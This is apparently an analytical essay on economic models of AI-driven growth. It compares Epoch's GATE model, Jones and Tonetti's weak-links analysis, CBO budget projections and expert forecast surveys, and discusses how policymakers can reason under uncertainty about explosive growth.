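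The spending recommended in GATE is so high because full automation would be extremely valuable. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho expect AI to capture much of that sum. If full automation would otherwise arrive in fifteen years, gaining an extra year of that $50 trillion by reaching it one year sooner is worth about $24 trillion today, at a discount rate of 5%. A planner who is sure of the outcome might well spend that much to save a year, but one who gives it a 50% chance would spend at most half as much.

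Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why nobody invests on this scale. AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits, but accounting for this with the model's R&D wedge hardly changes the first year's investment. This may be because even dividing research spending by ten slows the model's progress in chips and algorithms by only 28%. Adding investor uncertainty brings total investment down to 15% of world output. Investors may also fear regulation or high taxes, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or copy other investors. Potlogea and Ho write that it's "not entirely clear" to them why the gap between the model and actual investment is so large.

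They nevertheless treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI development might do. Epoch had explained the gap differently in its launch announcement, calling the investment figure unrealistic and attributing it to the model's simplifications. One of these is the assumption that AI without a body can replace all human labor, when in practice it would often need robots or other equipment. If Epoch's explanation is right, the recommendation is too high, and the gap is not evidence about whether investors are too cautious. Both explanations could be partly true, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap each accounts for.

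The increase in spending since 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, because an investment boom looks much the same at first whether investors are right about AI or too optimistic. A better test would be whether the returns on the new data centers are unusually high, since underinvestment means investors are passing up profitable projects.

### Publishing dated paths with disclaimers

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They took growth of 23% in 2027 as the model's default projection and gave it a probability of about one in a thousand. Benzell joked that the easiest way to reach that rate would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026. He pointed out that the average sector, counting manual work such as cleaning and mining, would have to grow this fast within two years.

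Readers will naturally take a chart with one default line and years along the bottom as a forecast. Epoch had already said that the default path was not its forecast, so Benzell and Fradkin were arguably criticizing a claim nobody made, but the warnings are in separate documents. Epoch's announcement also uses the word "predicts" for the model's results while advising against taking them as precise predictions. Some users want dates. In his review of the model, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked for calendar years such as 2027 on the axis instead of years since the start of the simulation. He also thought the paper should include example forecasts for people who work on AI timelines, and he found even the aggressive preset much slower than his own expectations.

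Epoch replies that explicit numbers make a debate more transparent. Golub agrees, writing that the model's equations give economists "a starting point to argue about". On the podcast, for example, Benzell objected that GATE needs one elasticity for every pair of tasks, including trimming hedges and driving a bus, and said he had no idea why 10% of tasks start out automated. The paper explains that Epoch chose this share so that spending on compute in the model matches actual spending. Benzell also distinguished prediction from scenario planning. Before working through the paper, he thought there was a 90% chance that such a model would be useful for planning, even though he dismissed GATE's figure for 2027.

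The $25 trillion figure is an even better example. If Epoch had said only that AI investment is too low, readers couldn't have seen that the optimal investment in its model is dozens of times what companies spend. Potlogea and Ho had to look for an explanation, and admit that they didn't have a complete one, because they had a specific number to account for.

This is a good defense of publishing the equations, the parameters and even implausible results, but a weaker one of the default path, since Epoch could publish all of these without showing visitors a single dated line first. The website could, for example, open with several paths from across the parameter ranges. Potlogea and Ho's own graph puts the share of automated tasks on the horizontal axis instead of the year, so it shows how growth changes with automation without dating either.

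Removing the dates makes the graph harder to prove wrong, because economists measure growth every year but have no agreed measure of the share of tasks that AI can do. But the dated path is not much of a test either. If the world economy grows by 3% in 2027, the default run will have been wrong by 20 percentage points, but its authors never believed the predicted number. For the year to count as a test, Epoch would have had to say in advance which growth rates would lead it to change the model.

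## How bottlenecks can delay an explosion: Jones and Tonetti

Potlogea and Ho concluded from GATE that skeptics overrate bottlenecks. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the γ condition, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti reached a very different conclusion from US economic history. Their model has a similar feedback loop and can end in explosive growth, but if AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. That figure comes from a March 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The paper went through several drafts with different numbers before appearing as a working paper in November.

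### Weak links

In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below 1, so an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In his May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because of a single faulty seal.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one half. Suppose one group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs. If X is the output of that group and Z the output of all other tasks, both relative to today, then total output relative to today is

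Y = 1 / (s/X + (1 − s)/Z)

If machines become infinitely productive at the first group, s/X disappears. With Z still at 1, output is

Y = 1/(1 − s)

Similarly, someone who spends half of a journey's travel time in a car and half on a ferry can at best halve the total by using a faster car. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by only about 2%. Infinite productivity in tasks that make up half of all costs would double output.

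For other values of σ below 1, output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its former level.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of costs | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

If σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite in every row.

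Jones and Tonetti use this formula as a warm-up for their full model. Because Z stays at 1, it assumes that people whose work machines take over produce nothing afterwards. With σ at 0.3, the gain from automating all cognitive work would rise from 19% to about 48% if the displaced workers took the jobs that remain for people and were as productive there as everyone else. Programmers can't all become good electricians or nurses, so the true gain probably lies somewhere in between.

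The software row also covers only the tasks that software already does. If AI-written software also took over accounting and legal research, s would be larger. The historical half of the paper is about the difference between improving machines at their old tasks and giving them new ones.

### How much of past growth came from automation

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines have done in each decade since 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked the tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry they studied, including only tasks that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950 and still exist. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. For US private business as a whole, the average automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.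 Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti then combine this rate with official data on output, inputs and incomes. As in the earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, automation has the same effect as making each worker more productive. With σ at 0.3, the effect is 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. The official data imply that workers' effective productivity rose by 2.3% a year, which leaves almost no growth to be explained by people getting better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950. Machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

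These bounds hold only if, on average, firms first automate the tasks where labor is expensive. The justification is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. They found that the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then. Machines would have become so good at their old tasks that those tasks cost almost nothing, and further improvements would have barely mattered. Infinitely productive software would be the same kind of progress, which by this account has contributed least to growth.

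The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that using ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results. They also attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation in that draft, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half. The figures may cover different industries and periods. In the March draft, the result is about half for retail and software, where the experiment stops automation in 1987 instead of 1950.

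### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set φ at −2 and assume that people get 0.5% better at each task every year.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. In one, machines improve as fast as they have in US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where people have automated about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. The table shows the March draft's results for income per person.

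| | AI continues the past | Machines everywhere improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with constant 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Long run | growth of 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

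The bottom row assumes that the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate two other endings. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines take over the last task at some finite date, growth explodes even in the first column. Yet for the next 75 years, income in the first column follows practically the same path under all three endings, so an economist in 2075 couldn't tell which one was coming, even with perfect data on the economy's past growth.

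Jones and Tonetti emphasize the shape of these paths more than their dates. In January they wrote in the paper's abstract that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than without the acceleration. The March abstract gives no future dates, only the finding that growth accelerates and that the acceleration is "remarkably slow". They call the simulations inherently speculative and the two cases extremes, but they consider the basic story of an acceleration held back by weak links "a robust prediction".

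Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, writes that nobody knows what automating intelligence will lead to and that his view will probably prove wrong in many respects. According to the article, he has been on leave from Stanford since the end of June as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished writing it.

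### A regime that depends on the second decimal

Whether growth explodes when the last tasks only gradually disappear depends on a version of the γ condition, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ > 1. They show that Φ can be approximated from data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98. (The full model gives 0.95.) For the computer industry it is about 2.

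At 0.98, small changes in the inputs move the economy across the threshold. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.32 would be enough, as would raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.75%. ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines did in 1957 can't be nearly that accurate. Jones and Tonetti's baseline was on the explosive side of the threshold in their January draft but had moved to the other side by the March draft. The projected gain in income by 2060 changed much less, from 19% to 13%, and was 15% in the May talk.

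The long-run growth rate of 19% is just as sensitive to the model's assumptions. It equals Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, which the model sets at 1% a year forever. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%, and if the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero. Changing these assumptions has little effect on the model's results for the next few decades.

In the fast case, explosive growth is a secure result in the model, but its timing is uncertain. Φ is 2, and no plausible error in σ would bring it below 1. But projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in the March draft to 13% in the May simulation. Both simulations begin in 2020 with growth of more than 4%, a rate the US economy has not sustained since then. If the same forty-year process started in 2026, the March model's singularity would move from about 2060 to 2066.

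### Is σ really that low?

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 partly on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. One review puts this elasticity at 0.3, and newer studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Firms can replace labor by changing how much of each task they do or by giving people's tasks to machines. Since σ covers only the first, it should be lower than the elasticity these studies measure.

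The other evidence is computers' share of US business income, which rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is 0.3. Suppose computing has become a hundred times cheaper since 2000. If people still used it for the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut its share to about 0.2%. The actual share is fifteen times as high, either because computers took over new tasks or because σ is much closer to 1, and we can't tell which from the income share alone.

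The studies of capital and labor also mostly observe modest changes in wages and prices. A factory's response to a 10% rise in the cost of labor is weak evidence about a world in which some kinds of work cost nothing. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however far the economy moves from its present state, but σ could rise or fall. People may run out of easy substitutions, which would lower it. Or very large amounts of one kind of work may make another unnecessary, which would raise it. Vaccines, for example, removed almost all the need to nurse polio patients in iron lungs, without making that nursing any cheaper.

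Such changes take time, which is a reason to expect substitution to be easier over decades than over a few years. Jones and Tonetti partly account for this, since machines in their model gradually take over people's tasks. Most long-run substitution happens this way. But their list includes only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, so it misses the iron-lung kind of substitution, in which people find a way to do without a task. This omission makes tasks look more indispensable than they are.

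### How quickly machines could reach the last tasks

The most direct challenge comes from *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to *Past Automation and Future AI*. The post accepts the low σ but disputes how long people will remain the bottleneck. The paper gives examples of work that people may still do for several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The post predicts that AI will surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to the question of when robots will match a typical worker at general physical labor.

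The model makes it easy to see what each forecast requires. As long as capital's share of income stays constant and other sources of productivity growth are negligible, income per person grows at about

0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% a year requires machines to take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year, four times the historical rate. Growth of 30% requires about 21%, twelve times the historical rate. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes much less difference, since it multiplies the effect of automation by only 1.6.

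The pace of automation also explains most of the gap between this model and GATE. The rough calculation for GATE held capital fixed and gave labor a weight of 0.65 in production, so growth was 0.65 × (automation rate)/(1 − σ). With 11% of the remaining tasks automated each year, growth came to 18%. Lowering the elasticity σ from GATE's 0.61 to 0.3 reduces growth to 10%. Keeping GATE's elasticity but using the historical automation rate of 1.7% reduces it to 2.8%. In these two models, the assumed speed of automation matters more than weak links, to which *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) largely attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies.

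The blog post's main evidence for a faster timeline is AI's progress on cognitive tasks, such as METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer ones. The post predicts similar progress in physical work. AI's growing generality is a good reason not to extrapolate an automation rate from data that end between 2017 and 2023, but it is weaker evidence about robots, which also have to be cheap, reliable and numerous. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a desert race in 2005. But work on them began long before general-purpose AI, so they may be a poor guide to how long similar projects will take now.

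σ would still matter even if robots could do everything people do. The post forecasts other weak links after 2030, particularly energy. If energy accounted for 5% of costs and stayed fixed while everything else became infinitely productive, output would rise only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Removing people as the bottleneck may therefore produce a large burst of growth without a lasting explosion, depending on how fast machines can expand the energy supply.

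### Planning for ten or twenty years

Suppose a finance ministry wants to forecast tax revenue in the 2040s. Knowing for certain that growth will eventually explode would hardly help. In the January draft, if AI continues past trends, income per person after twenty years is about 4% above its old trend, whether or not growth eventually explodes. In the March draft, if machines everywhere improve as computers have, it is 2.4 times the trend. The ministry needs to know how fast automation will proceed, and the model's assumptions about that speed are based on the past.

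Growth could also exceed the fast case, which assumes that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, when people still did most of the research and engineering. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, published scenarios in September 2026 that range from less than half a percentage point of extra GDP growth by 2030 to growth of 15% a year. In the fastest one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which means taking over about 15% of the remaining cognitive work each year. The economy then grows more than twice as fast in 2030 as in the case Jones and Tonetti described as an extreme.

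Other economists give a narrower range. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to explode but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. In the formula above, 4% to 5% growth requires machines to take over roughly 3% of the remaining tasks each year, nearly twice the historical rate. The baseline is a judgment about how quickly firms will put AI to use, and doesn't follow from the low σ or the explosion condition.

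The dangers of AI could arrive quickly even if growth is slow. In the paper on which the May talk is partly based, Jones argues that large economic gains require machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, while an attacker may need to damage only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab long before it transforms the economy. In the talk, Jones said that spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of one percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

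## How forecasters and policymakers should weigh each kind of output

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, needs a growth rate for every year of its budget projections, so it has to estimate AI's effect on growth. According to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth in private business outside farming over the next decade. That sector is about three quarters of the economy, so the effect on the whole economy is about 0.075 points a year, close to Acemoglu's 0.07.

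Quartz quotes CBO's explanation that the gain comes from generative AI applications "currently in production", which firms take years to build into their work. The estimate therefore seems to leave little room for better AI. In a Columbia Gorge News article, Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, says he would assume a bigger boost, but "I don't think anybody can know" the real number.

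The assumption about AI hardly affects CBO's overall projection. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It also gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2036. That range is about thirty times as wide as the assumed effect of AI. The administration expects 3.0% growth, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. After ten years, that would make the economy 12% larger than CBO projects.

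CBO also publishes conditional projections. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four scenarios in which the economy is worse for the budget than expected. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, an increase of at most 1.6%. These scenarios can represent a bad decade, but the changes are too small to represent a different growth regime.

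### Manski on incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has long criticized official single-number forecasts. Manski (2014) notes that people have interpreted the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 as requiring CBO to give point predictions, or "scores", of a bill's effect on the budget. An article on VoxEU calls such scores "conventional certitudes", meaning predictions that people generally accept as true but that may not be. CBO's director sent them to congressional leaders without any measure of uncertainty, even for legislation as complicated as the 2010 health care reform. CBO's growth projections are better in this respect because they come with ranges.

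Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers report exact predictions that follow only from assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he examines the incentives that make this tempting and concludes that it has some appeal in a few limited contexts at most.

Manski's remedy is to report an interval, which is still numerical, so his advice does not limit forecasters to trusting qualitative results. Weak assumptions usually give only bounds on a quantity, and Manski values bounds because they show how much each additional assumption contributes to the answer. For example, in the equation for ideas with growth starting at 2%, the singularity is 50 to 200 years away if φ is known only to lie between 1.25 and 2, and naming a single year requires claiming to know φ exactly.

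However, an interval is no more credible than its assumptions. Nearly all the published estimates based on task shares leave out feedback from AI to research, so the true effect could lie far outside their range. The range shows how much economists disagree about the inputs and isn't a bound in Manski's sense.

### Decisions that depend on magnitudes

A government would struggle to write a budget if it knew only the direction of AI's economic effects and not their size. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half a percentage point of TFP growth each year would lower the final figure by 39 points, so debt would still rise to 136% of GDP. A government that knew only that faster growth reduces debt relative to GDP, as CBO's analysis finds, could easily conclude that AI will solve the problem.

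The 39 points also depend on what Congress does. About 30 of them come from federal spending that grows more slowly than GDP. In the past, Congress has kept much of this spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, a large part of the improvement would disappear.

Even among numerical results, an estimated change is often easier to defend than a projected level. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes an earlier CBO projection in which debt reaches 156% of GDP by 2055, or 113% if productivity grows half a percentage point faster. Within a year, the thirty-year baseline had risen by 19 points. Dynan and her co-authors could still apply the effects of faster growth estimated in 2025 to the new baseline. They find that faster growth lowers debt by 39 points instead of 43, partly because they assume that a larger share of spending keeps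 pace with GDP.

Dated numbers also let us find out who forecasts well, which we can't do with the claim that growth will explode eventually. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance that US growth will average more than 4% from 2025 to 2029, and another gives 30%. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.09. If it does, they score 0.90 and 0.49.

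Scoring has identified people with real skill. "Superforecasters" are mostly people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, and they continued to do well for several years afterwards. But the tournament's questions were geopolitical and resolved fairly soon, whereas a change of growth regime may happen only once. If one forecaster gives it a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%, ten years without it are only about one and a half times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the 5% forecast. Scores are therefore good evidence about whose forecasts of next year's growth to trust, but weak evidence about who is right on explosive growth.

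### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners, is the largest attempt to collect numerical forecasts for both ordinary and rapid AI progress. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took eight hours to answer on average.

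Participants first gave their overall forecasts for the US economy. They then gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030 and forecasts for the economy under each. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

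Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
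| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. If an economist kept the same probabilities but expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the average would be 6.2%. The average therefore depends much more on how rapid AI progress would affect growth than on whether the probability of such progress is 10% or 20%.

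The economists expected larger effects on employment. In their median forecast, 58.3% of adults are working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. The figure is 55.0% with rapid AI progress and 59.2% with slow progress, a difference of roughly ten million people.

Karger and colleagues also examined why economists disagree. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. In the survey, disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3% of the total variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16%. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16% may still reflect different ideas of AI, since two people can both imagine "rapid progress" and have very different AI capabilities in mind.

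The survey is strong evidence that few participants think explosive growth is the most likely outcome, even with very capable AI, but much weaker evidence that they consider it almost impossible. Participants gave three rates that they thought growth had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of staying below. The economists' medians for the rapid scenario were 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%. An economist who agreed with all this but added a 5% chance of 30% growth would answer about 1.2%, 3.4% and 6.0%, which would look the same as ordinary caution. Yet their *average* forecast would rise from 3.3% to 4.6%. Karger and colleagues then fitted a bell curve to each person's answers, which gives 30% growth practically no chance, and capped growth at 10% so that extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance.

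The sample is another weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but the final sample contains 121, and only two of its economists came from the especially well-known group. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the survey's graphs of past growth may have led participants to forecast growth closer to past rates. The survey closed before much of the AI progress of 2026. Participants in a separate survey in February 2026 considered the rapid scenario more likely, but their economic forecasts were little different.

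Forecasts also explain little about which policies people support. The public and economists forecast similar growth, but 57% of the public support a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. More accurate growth forecasts would probably not settle that dispute.

### Averaging over growth regimes

Someone who takes explosive growth seriously can give each regime a probability and a separate forecast. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives about 50% odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor, according to Karger and colleagues' summary. The paper stresses that regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling AI could prevent it. Davidson's 30% estimate for this century has a similar condition. A government can learn little from either figure about the next ten years. If such AI already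 existed and the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2100 would mean about a 9% chance by 2036.

Suppose, then, that there is a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2.5% growth. The average is

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 2.5% = 5.25%

Growth is not close to 5.25% in either regime, so a forecaster who gives only this number hides their most important belief, that growth will either stay ordinary or become enormous.

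The average can badly mislead a government. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that growth of 5% to 6% would be needed to steady the US debt. In this example there is a 90% chance that growth will be 2.5% and debt will keep rising, but a treasury that used the average of 5.25% would conclude that growth alone might steady the debt.

Compounding causes another problem. The table shows total output relative to today if each regime lasts for the whole period.

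| Years from now | Output at 2.5% growth | Output at 30% growth | Average output, weighted by probability | Steady growth that would produce the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 5.25% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 9.7% |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2,620 | 264 | 20% |

The table shows that no single growth rate can represent both regimes, although thirty years of 30% growth is hardly a serious forecast. The ordinary regime's share of average output falls from more than half after one year to less than 1% after thirty.

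The median has the opposite problem, because it barely responds to the chance of explosive growth. If growth in the ordinary regime typically varies by 1.5 points around 2.5%, a 10% chance of explosive growth puts the overall median at 2.7%. Raising that chance to 20% increases the average by 2.75 points but the median by only about 0.3. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its projections could be reasonable and still barely reflect a 10% chance of explosive growth. A range with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome wouldn't reveal it either.

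The average is still the right number when gains and losses are proportional to growth. In this example, a bond that pays a dollar for each percentage point of growth next year is worth $5.25 to a buyer who doesn't mind risk. The average doesn't work for decisions that depend on whether growth passes some level, as with the debt.

The more serious objection is that the 10% doesn't come from a model. Average growth would be 3.05% if the probability were 2%, and 8% if it were 20%. Manski's criticism applies here too, because an exact probability of an unprecedented event can be as incredible as an exact date. The best reason for giving a probability anyway is that every plan implies one. A government that prepares only for ordinary growth treats the chance of anything else as negligible, and it's better to say so openly. Using a range such as 2% to 20% also lets policymakers check whether their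 decision would change within it.

### Policies that work in more than one regime

Dynan and colleagues decline to give probabilities, a task they consider "exceedingly difficult". They work through four scenarios for the next thirty years. In these scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point or a full point to annual TFP growth, and the gains go to everyone, to the richest fifth of households or only to owners of capital. In the harshest scenario, the number of workers falls by 6%. They then look for policies that would be useful in several scenarios, such as a small program for displaced workers that Congress could expand later.

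Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a general approach of this kind called robust decision making. They look for a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between how well a policy performs in a given future and how well the best available policy would have performed there.

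The invented figures below are the total costs, in billions of dollars, of three policies for workers who may lose their jobs to AI. Each total includes the harm to workers whom the policy fails to help.

| Policy | Cost if few jobs disappear | Cost if many jobs disappear | Regret if few disappear | Regret if many disappear | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
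| Full program now | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Small program that expands automatically | 5 | 55 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

The small program is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest possible regret is smaller than that of any other option. This comparison doesn't require probabilities. If we add them, the small program has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of mass job losses is between 10% and 62.5%, so officials who disagree about whether that chance is 15% or 50% can agree on the policy. Below 10%, waiting is cheaper on average, so someone very skeptical about AI would still have a reason to object.

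Dynan and her co-authors suggest automatic triggers for such programs. For example, help for displaced workers could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could start buying shares in companies if capital's share of income passed a set level. They argue against waiting mainly because economists are slow to recognize large changes and legislators are even slower to respond. Much of the policy debate about Chinese competition began only after the damage to American manufacturing towns had become entrenched.

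A trigger has to work in time, though. If the small program expanded so late that mass job losses cost 90 instead of 55, its largest regret would be 50, and the full program would be the better choice. The small program would not be cheaper than both alternatives at any probability. A trigger based on unemployment could easily be too slow if many people stop looking for work, since official statistics no longer count them as unemployed.

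Oddly, adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret. For example, a fourth policy might cost 80 if few jobs disappear and only 5 if many do. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody who goes by largest regret would choose it, but it raises every other policy's regret in the bad case by 35. The small program's largest regret is now 50 and the full program's is 35, so the full program replaces the small one as the choice. This is a good reason to look at the whole table rather than only its last column.

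Finally, a table of regimes can test a policy only against the futures it includes. Growth in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios stays far below 30% a year, and well below even the 15% in Korinek and colleagues' fastest scenario. A table that lists only growth rates would also miss how the distribution of the gains affects government debt. In Dynan and colleagues' results, an extra percentage point of TFP growth would leave debt after thirty years 94 points lower than CBO projects, and below today's level, if the gains went to both the labor and the capital income of the richest fifth. If the gains went only to capital, which the government taxes less, debt would still rise.

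### What evidence should change the probability

A threshold condition, such as the claim that growth explodes if γ is above 1, can be tested once somebody measures the quantities in it or specifies what the economy should look like on the way to explosive growth. Next year's GDP alone can't refute it. Critics can object that such conditions are safe only because they claim so little, but that is true only of the bare claim that growth will explode someday. Any observation in the next decade is about equally likely whether that claim is true or false.

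Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in probability:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if growth is taking off) / (probability of the observation if it isn't)

Suppose productivity growth averages 2% a year in normal times and varies randomly by about one point from year to year. A takeoff that had already begun might raise the average to 5% if it started fast, or only to 2.5% if it started slowly. The table shows how an initial probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) for each kind of takeoff would change, compared only with normal growth.

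| Observed productivity growth | Chance of a fast takeoff | Chance of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% for one year | 0.2% | 9% |
| Average of 2.1% over five years | practically 0 | 7% |
| Average of 3% over five years | under 0.01% | 42% |
| Average of 4% over five years | 99.5% | 90% |

US output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The top row shows that one year of growth at that rate nearly rules out a fast takeoff already under way, but is almost no evidence against a slow one. It is no evidence about whether a takeoff will start in 2035.

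These numbers assume that normal growth is the only alternative. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appeared small so far and that the recent improvement probably had causes that predate generative AI. If productivity can rise for other reasons, five years of strong growth is weaker evidence of a takeoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, without any takeoff, growth averages 3% for five years. Seeing 3% would then raise the chance of a slow takeoff from 10% to 25% instead of 42%. Other indicators, such as the shares of capital that Nordhaus proposed to watch, help because an ordinary productivity boom need not change them in the same way a takeoff would.

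Forecasters can also use threshold conditions to decide what to measure before growth changes. For example, whether software research can speed itself up depends heavily on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. A forecaster who thinks this is equally likely to be easy or hard, and who gives an acceleration a 60% chance if it's easy and 5% if it's hard, would put the overall probability at 32.5%.

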